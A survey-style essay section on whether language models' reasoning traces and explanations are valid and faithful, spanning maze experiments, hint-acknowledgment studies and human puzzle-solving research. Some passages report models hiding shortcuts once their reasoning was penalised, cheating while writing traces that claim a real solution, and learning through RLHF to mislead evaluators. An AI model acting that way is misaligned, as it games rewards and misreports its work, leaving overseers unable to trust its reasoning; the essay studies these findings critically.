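Mazes allow a cleaner comparison. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a correct path, and a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells it considered. A program then checked every operation in the traces the models produced. Next, the researchers applied GRPO with a reward that depended only on the path. The table gives results on new mazes of the kind each model had trained on. The last column is the product of the other two.

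| Mazes | Path correct | Trace valid, among correct paths | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops, before | 79.9% | 97.1% | 78% |
| Without loops, after | 89.6% | 98.2% | 88% |
| With loops, before | 56.2% | 81.1% | 46% |
| With loops, after | 89.1% | 43.4% | 39% |

The last column is CoT-Pass@K with K = 1. This score rose for one model and fell for the other, although both models found more correct paths. In the mazes with loops, answer-only training improved the solutions but made the traces worse.

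This result counts against the theorem, whose condition seems to hold here. The checker accepts a trace only if it leads to the path the model gives, so a valid trace always comes with a correct path. The weak point is probably the step from the average advantage to the conclusion that sound reasoning must become more common. One update changes a neural network's output on many problems at once, and the effect on new mazes also depends on how the change generalizes. The result is also limited because these models had about 380 million parameters and wrote only search operations, and a single bad operation among thousands of tokens made the whole trace invalid.

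### How a right answer survives bad reasoning

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied unsound solutions that still reached the right answer, produced by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rewarded only for its final answers. In some of these solutions, the argument breaks down and the correct result then appears without a derivation, which they call a miracle step. GPT-4's unexplained "16 April" looks much the same.

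To see where such answers come from, they made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. The correct one was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They suggest that the model had probably memorized some answers and jumped to them when the derivation failed. A correct answer could appear among 64 guesses without being memorized, but the difference between the two groups fits their explanation. A reward based only on the final answer encourages such jumps as much as it encourages deriving the answer.

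Newer models may reach right answers through faulty reasoning less often. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step. That is far below the half that Guo and colleagues found, but the two studies counted errors differently. Guo and colleagues counted gaps in logic against the mathematics solutions, whereas Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as false merely because its justification was incomplete. Yeadon and colleagues did count false claims in ideas that the model explored and later dropped, so the errors in some of the 24 solutions may not have affected the argument.

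### Rewarding the steps as well

If the problem is that training doesn't reward the reasoning steps, an obvious remedy is to reward them. Mang and colleagues trained a grader to score whole solutions against a list of requirements for each problem, and used its scores as the reward. Miracle steps fell by 71%. The chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts at an AIME 2024 problem had both a correct answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

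This works only as well as the grader does, and a grader given the correct answer may mostly check whether the solution's answer matches it. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the physics solutions, with and without the correct answer. Having the answer helped the models catch 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. It brought no detectable improvement on the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a false step. When the researchers told the models that a solution's wrong answer was the certified one, seven of them flagged that solution less often, by 66 percentage points on average. A reward from such a grader could miss the same flawed explanations that answer-only rewards miss.

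### Explanations after the answer, traces before it

So far this section has covered whether steps are valid, which is a separate question from whether the text is faithful to what produced the answer. Only a reasoning trace comes early enough that it could have influenced the answer. Users may instead see a summary of the trace, which is neither the trace itself nor an ordinary explanation of the answer. *Position* (2025), which argues against calling traces "thinking", says one developer's products show such summaries.

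*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains how a reasoning trace can be useful without being an explanation. In its analogy, you are solving a problem on a whiteboard but lose all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, you can read the board and add one word. You would write down intermediate results but not most of the thinking behind them, and you might use abbreviations only you understand. A language model is in a similar position, because the text so far is all that carries over from one word to the next.

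Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program that computes each number from the ones before it needs the first five to get 42, but those five don't show the formula. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and still report 42. Someone who took the written numbers literally would misunderstand them.

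For the muddy children puzzle, a trace might contain the list "110, 101, 011, 111", which later steps can use even if the trace doesn't show how the model arrived at it. This argument is about what is possible, and the example of adding 10 was constructed, not observed in a chat model. Levy and colleagues go further, saying flatly that traces are not faithful explanations. The studies they cite show that traces are sometimes incomplete or misleading, so traces are unreliable, but some may still be accurate.

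### Traces about the wrong maze

The maze experiments also show that text can help a model even when it isn't about the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues trained more models after shuffling the traces, so that each maze kept its correct path but had a trace from a different maze. The table again gives the share of correct paths on new mazes of the kind used in training.

| Training examples | Mazes without loops | Mazes with loops |
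|---|---|---|
| Traces that fit the maze | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% |

A model trained on the loop-free mazes with no traces found only 10% of the paths. The models trained on shuffled traces never produced a valid trace, yet they did as well as the others or much better. Writing text before the answer evidently helped, perhaps because it gave the model more computation or because the regular format made training easier. Accuracy fell when only a small share of the traces came from other mazes, so consistency seems to have mattered more than relevance.

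GPT-4o mini's improvement on knights-and-knaves puzzles after training on flawed explanations supports the same conclusion. But training a model on shuffled traces practically teaches it that the trace is unrelated to the maze. The maze experiment shows that irrelevant traces can accompany good answers, but it doesn't show that the traces of ordinary chat models are irrelevant.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much the answer depends on the trace in models trained the usual way. They cut a trace of T tokens short after k tokens and made the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability it then gives to its original answer, the causal importance of the reasoning is:

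CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two probabilities are equal and at most 1 if measured in bits. A score near 0 means the model would have given the same answer without most of the trace.

During answer-only training of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of task, this score fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where the trace ended up mattering little and giving another model little useful information, training without any trace worked about as well. Training first on a small set of good traces raised the score, as did adding the score to the reward.

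Yu and colleagues take a score near 0 to mean that the model's answer was fixed before it wrote the trace. A score that is merely low may instead mean that the model solved the problem early in the trace. If the first tenth contains the solution and the rest only checks it, the trace can score at most 0.1, although its beginning was essential. A high score doesn't show that the steps are valid, since a model can depend heavily on a wrong step.

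### Whether models mention a hint

Another test of faithfulness adds a hint to the question and looks for it in the reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that suggest a wrong answer, on questions that the model answers correctly without them. The score is:

faithfulness = (switches to the hinted answer where the trace acknowledges the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

For example, a user might add to the muddy children puzzle, "My teacher thinks that only Carol is muddy." If the model now gives that answer, a faithful trace would include the teacher's opinion as a reason. A trace that instead presents the answer as a deduction from the children's silence must contain a false premise or an invalid step, because the puzzle doesn't imply that only Carol is muddy. An unacknowledged influence can therefore lead a model to give an invalid explanation that sounds valid.

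*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an open-weight reasoning model, and separates the trace from the text of the answer:

| | Answer text acknowledges the hint | Answer text omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace acknowledges the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The trace acknowledged the hint in about 88% of cases, but the answer text did so in only 33%. A user who reads only the final explanation would usually miss what swayed the model. The 88% may be too high because the count relies on keywords, and a trace can mention a hint without identifying it as a reason for the answer. Both figures also cover only cases with a planted hint, so they don't show that 88% of traces are faithful in general. In *Lie to Me* (2026), acknowledgment rates varied widely among model families, but every family acknowledged hints that exert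 social pressure less often than hints that involve breaking a rule.

Training can also make reasoning traces less open. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without that pressure.

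A penalty can have a similar effect even when it doesn't target mentions of shortcuts in the trace. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models trained with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its original outputs. The models learned to cheat on the task while writing traces that described actually solving it. One plausible reason is that the penalty kept the traces close to what the models would have written before they learned to cheat.

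### From the text to the computation

An invalid explanation does not prove that the computation behind the answer was invalid. The models trained on shuffled traces wrote about the wrong maze every time, but they still found most of the paths. They could not have solved that many 900-cell mazes by luck, so something in the computation must have tracked the real maze.

A valid explanation also does not prove that the computation was sound. A model could answer a puzzle from a superficial cue or a remembered solution and then write out every elimination correctly. *Beyond Memorization* acknowledges a similar limit on its sorting of Gemini's traces.

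How much an explanation's faithfulness matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A valid deduction from the facts of the puzzle establishes who is muddy, regardless of how the model produced it. It is much weaker evidence that the model will reason correctly when private envelopes replace the father's public announcement, because that depends on the method the model actually used.

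## How people solve these puzzles and judge explanations

People also make mistakes about who knows what, so a model's error rate is hard to interpret without a human error rate for comparison. People also read the explanations and decide whether to believe them. The experiments on how people solve problems used problems about knowledge, but the experiments on how people judge explanations used trivia, exam questions, reading comprehension, programming and arithmetic. Applying those later results to the muddy children puzzle requires assuming that people judge explanations about knowledge in a similar way.

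### Two experts on short puzzles

The best human scores come from the two language processing researchers who labelled MindGames puzzles for Sileo and Lernould. They judged 50 puzzles from each of the four situations, told only to decide whether the statement followed. They were 94% accurate, which is about 12 mistakes in 200 puzzles. GPT-4 made six mistakes in 20. A solver as accurate as the researchers would make six or more mistakes in 20 less than 0.1% of the time, so GPT-4 was almost certainly less accurate, though 20 puzzles were too few to distinguish its accuracy from GPT-3.5's.

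Most of the researchers' errors came from confusing "know whether" with "know that", which is more a reading mistake than a failure to eliminate possible worlds. Someone can correctly work out that Alice knows she is clean and still mark "Alice knows whether she is muddy" as false. The two researchers also study language professionally, so they are not typical solvers, and Sileo and Lernould suggest testing people of different ages and educational backgrounds.

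### Students and Cheryl's Birthday

In a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, *Cutting Cheryl's Birthday cake*, Minculescu (2024) tested people with less training on harder puzzles. Forty-nine bachelor's students who had never studied the logic of knowledge had 45 minutes to solve eight variants of Cheryl's Birthday with pen and paper. As in the original, Albert knows the month and Bernard knows the day. Some variants replaced the birthday with a coffee order, a toy or a hairstyle.

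The puzzles differed in how many times the solver had to switch to another person's point of view. The table gives the results for the 42 students who finished all eight.

| Switches | Opening statement | Reply | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bernard: "I know" | None | 82.1% | 131 seconds |
| 2 | Albert: "I don't know" | Bernard now knows | 51.2% | 194 seconds |
| 3 | Albert: "I know that you don't know" | Bernard now knows | 34.5% | 258 seconds |
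| 4 | Bernard: "I know that you know that I don't know" | Albert now knows | 2.4% | 262 seconds |

Each puzzle had 13 possible answers: ten dates, "I don't know", "No solution" and "Multiple solutions", so random guessing would be right 7.7% of the time. On the hardest puzzles, the students gave only two right answers out of 84 (2.4%), which suggests that something was leading them to particular wrong answers.

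The dates in the hardest puzzle are:

- 15 or 18 May
- 14 or 15 June
- 17 or 18 July
- 16 or 17 August
- 16 or 17 September

Only the number 14 occurs once, and it is in June, so Albert knows that Bernard doesn't know the date only if the month isn't June. For Bernard to be sure that Albert knows this, Bernard's number must not occur in June. This rules out 14 June, 15 June and 15 May. Albert then says he knows the date, so his month must have only one date left, and the answer is 18 May.

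The most common answer was 15 June, given in about 26% of the replies. A solver gets this date by treating Bernard's statement as a plain "I don't know", which removes only 14 June and leaves June as the only month with a single date. Another 13% of the replies were 14 June, which is the answer if Bernard's statement is shortened to "I know".

Minculescu proposes that people who cannot process a statement with several nested "knows" drop some of them, usually from the front, until they can process the rest. But no single limit on the number of "knows" fits all the results. If everyone could process two, they would reduce a statement in the hardest puzzle to "You know that I don't know" and conclude that the puzzle has no solution, but only 7% did. If everyone could process only one, people would solve the puzzles that open with "I know that you don't know" only by luck.

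Perhaps students dropped more "knows" when they got stuck. Dropping one from the hardest puzzle leaves two dates in every remaining month, so Albert's reply makes no sense and the solver can tell that something is wrong. Dropping two leads to a single date, so the solver gets no such warning. In the puzzles with three switches, dropping the outer "I know" also leads to a dead end. The missing warning, rather than the extra switch, may therefore explain part of the fall from 34.5% to 2.4%. It would also explain why the students spent hardly any longer on the hardest puzzles.

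GPT-4 made much the same mistake in the altered Cheryl's Birthday puzzle, where it removed too few dates after "I know that you don't know". It gave the right answer in one of three runs, and the students were right about a third of the time on puzzles that open with the same statement. Three runs are too few for a comparison, but people clearly make this mistake too.

GPT-4's solutions to the original wording of Cheryl's Birthday contained no errors. Most of the students probably could not have matched them, but GPT-4 had very likely seen the puzzle in training. Five students had also seen it or a similar puzzle before, and they did better than the others.

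Tests on people can also have shortcuts. Minculescu discusses earlier experiments with a card game called Aces and Eights, in which a player who always says "I don't know" can seem to solve rounds that require deep reasoning about the other players. This is one reason the Groningen puzzles had 13 possible answers.

### Crediting people with knowledge they lack

Most everyday reasoning about knowledge is much simpler than Cheryl's Birthday, and people make systematic errors there too. In *Naïve epistemics* (*Cognition*, 2026), Bio and Khemlani asked participants what, if anything, follows from descriptions like this one. Taylor is in the study, and the library is locked. Taylor knows that if the library contains a globe, the password must be "pear". The library does contain a globe.

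It follows that the password is "pear", but Taylor can't see into the library and so may not know this. Bio and Khemlani call the conclusion "Taylor knows that the password is 'pear'" an omniscience error.

In five versions of the experiment, 240 online participants built their conclusions by clicking on words and phrases. The share of omniscience errors ranged from 17% to 50%. The higher figures somewhat overstate the problem, because in half of the problems in three of the versions, the character was in the same room as the object and could reasonably have seen it. But in the first version, participants made the error 33% of the time even when the room was locked. In two other versions, participants were told explicitly that the character did not know about the object, and they still made the error 27% and 17% of the time.

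The clickable phrases included "knows" and "believes", which may have suggested the idea to participants. When another 55 participants typed their own answers, the rate fell to 13%.

Bio and Khemlani also asked 36 people yes-or-no questions about nested statements, and some of the answers conflict with the logic of knowledge:

| Premise | Proposed conclusion | Does it follow? | Share who said yes |
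|---|---|---|---|
| Amari knows that Riley knows that the animal is a buzzard | Amari knows that it is a buzzard | Yes | 67% |
| Amari believes that Riley knows that it is a buzzard | It is a buzzard | No | 81% |
| Amari believes that Riley believes that it is a buzzard | Riley knows that it is a buzzard | No | 53% |

Ordinary usage partly explains the 81%. People who say that someone "knows" something usually accept it as true themselves, even when they are reporting a third person's belief. But its truth doesn't logically follow, since Amari may be wrong about what Riley knows.

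### Where people and models differ

Six models made the omniscience error in the story about the alien control room. People seem to make it less often, since the two people who tried some of the stories in that test did much better than any model without special instructions.

People seem less likely than language models to answer a famous puzzle instead of the one they were given. In the riddle test, people did much better than the average model on the altered riddles, although the models did far better on the originals. Someone who has never heard a riddle can't be misled by remembering its solution.

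Models probably do better than people on puzzles that require many steps of elimination. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly always right on the ordinary muddy children puzzle with ten children. Nobody seems to have tested people on that version, but the Groningen students' results make it unlikely that untrained solvers would match Gemini.

These comparisons concern answers and conclusions. Neither Minculescu nor Bio and Khemlani graded full written explanations, so their results don't show whether people who make errors also write explanations that read like valid deductions.

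The omniscience error could also affect people as readers. Someone reading the invented explanation of the muddy children puzzle already knows that Carol is clean. Readers who tend to assume characters know what they themselves know might accept that Carol knows this too, without asking how she could have worked it out. This is a guess, because there seems to be no published experiment in which people look for errors in explanations of such puzzles.

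### Longer explanations and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how explanations affect trust. They had 301 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. The questions were trivia or multiple-choice exam questions on subjects that most participants had not studied.

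The researchers used a score called AUC to measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that someone gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60 with the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

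In a further experiment with 179 of the participants, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest replies, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. They scored 0.54 on this with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word replies, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

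The wording also affected people's confidence, which was lower with "I am not sure" than with "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers selected these cases from existing data and did not test a model that words its answers to match its confidence.

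How far this applies to puzzles about knowledge depends on whether the reader checks the steps. Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly couldn't check the model's answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right less often than the model had been. A puzzle about knowledge contains everything needed to check the explanation, so a longer explanation could help a careful reader by leaving fewer gaps. A reader who doesn't check, like those participants, may find a twenty-step deduction more reassuring than a five-step one, even though it has more steps that could be wrong.

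### Arguments trained to persuade

If readers find some faulty arguments convincing, training on human ratings might produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A different team, whose first author is also called Wen, is behind the theorem about answer-only rewards.

In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five experienced readers each had three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program written by another small model. In both tasks, the evaluators judged outputs from two versions of the model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, without knowing which version had written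 each output.

For the reading task, the reward came from a model trained to imitate human judgments of either similar arguments or chatbot replies in general. For programming, the reward came from passing the two easiest tests, which stood in for the quick checks people do.

| Task and reward | All judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
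|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Wen and colleagues also read the model's arguments. Before reinforcement learning, its arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. An argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments sounded more valid because they were more consistent, their invented evidence was more convincing, and their errors in causal reasoning were harder to spot.

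Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* has since cast doubt on this result. They examined the code and found that training cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model never saw the passages. The Llama model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and training could reward little except sounding right.

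Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general chatbot ratings, using full passages, a newer Llama model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer went up while accuracy went down. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, which goes further than their evidence. When they cut the text again and kept the newer model and prompt, accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the original pattern did not return, so the change of model or prompt must also have mattered.

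In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team says that cutting long inputs is common in practice. They say they withheld the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with human evaluators, and they examined only one of the three set-ups in detail. Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models more misleading, but the evaluators still accepted many more wrong answers once the arguments became more polished, whatever led the model to write them.

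The evaluators had three minutes to judge passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time, so they often had to rely on how the argument sounded. The muddy children puzzle, by contrast, fits into a short paragraph, and a reader with a pencil could list all eight worlds in three minutes.

### Reading a trace by eye

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell how a model used its own reasoning trace. The researchers showed 80 people with university degrees parts of traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written while solving school arithmetic problems. Participants had to say which of four earlier sentences the model had depended on when it wrote a target sentence. The model depended on a sentence if deleting only that sentence would make it write something different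 from the target. Participants also saw how this different version would begin.

The researchers had found the right answers by deleting sentences one at a time and letting the model continue. Participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. Nobody got half of the 50 questions right. Taking longer did not help, and neither did a scientific background or frequent use of AI. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the majority was right 40% of the time. Scores were higher for DeepSeek-R1's traces (38%) than for Qwen's (21%).

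One question shows why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model starts its next one with "So first, maybe I should find". An earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint would be the more obvious choice.

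This notion of dependence is poorly suited to judging whether an argument is valid. Deleting the sentence about the 60 metres changes nothing because the model can still read that fact in the problem. Deleting the remark about going step by step changes what the model writes next, even though the remark supports no conclusion. In another question, the deletion led the model to start working out 25% of 16 with a decimal instead of dividing by four. People who picked the logically relevant sentence were in a sense answering a different question, and often a sensible one.

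Levy and colleagues conclude that people should investigate traces rather than take them at face value. Their results support this for questions about faithfulness, at least for these two models on easy arithmetic. The participants never had to judge whether a step follows, so the results don't show that people are bad at it. In a trace about the muddy children, a remark such as "let me list the possibilities" might affect the next sentence more than restating the father's announcement does, but only the announcement can justify removing 000.
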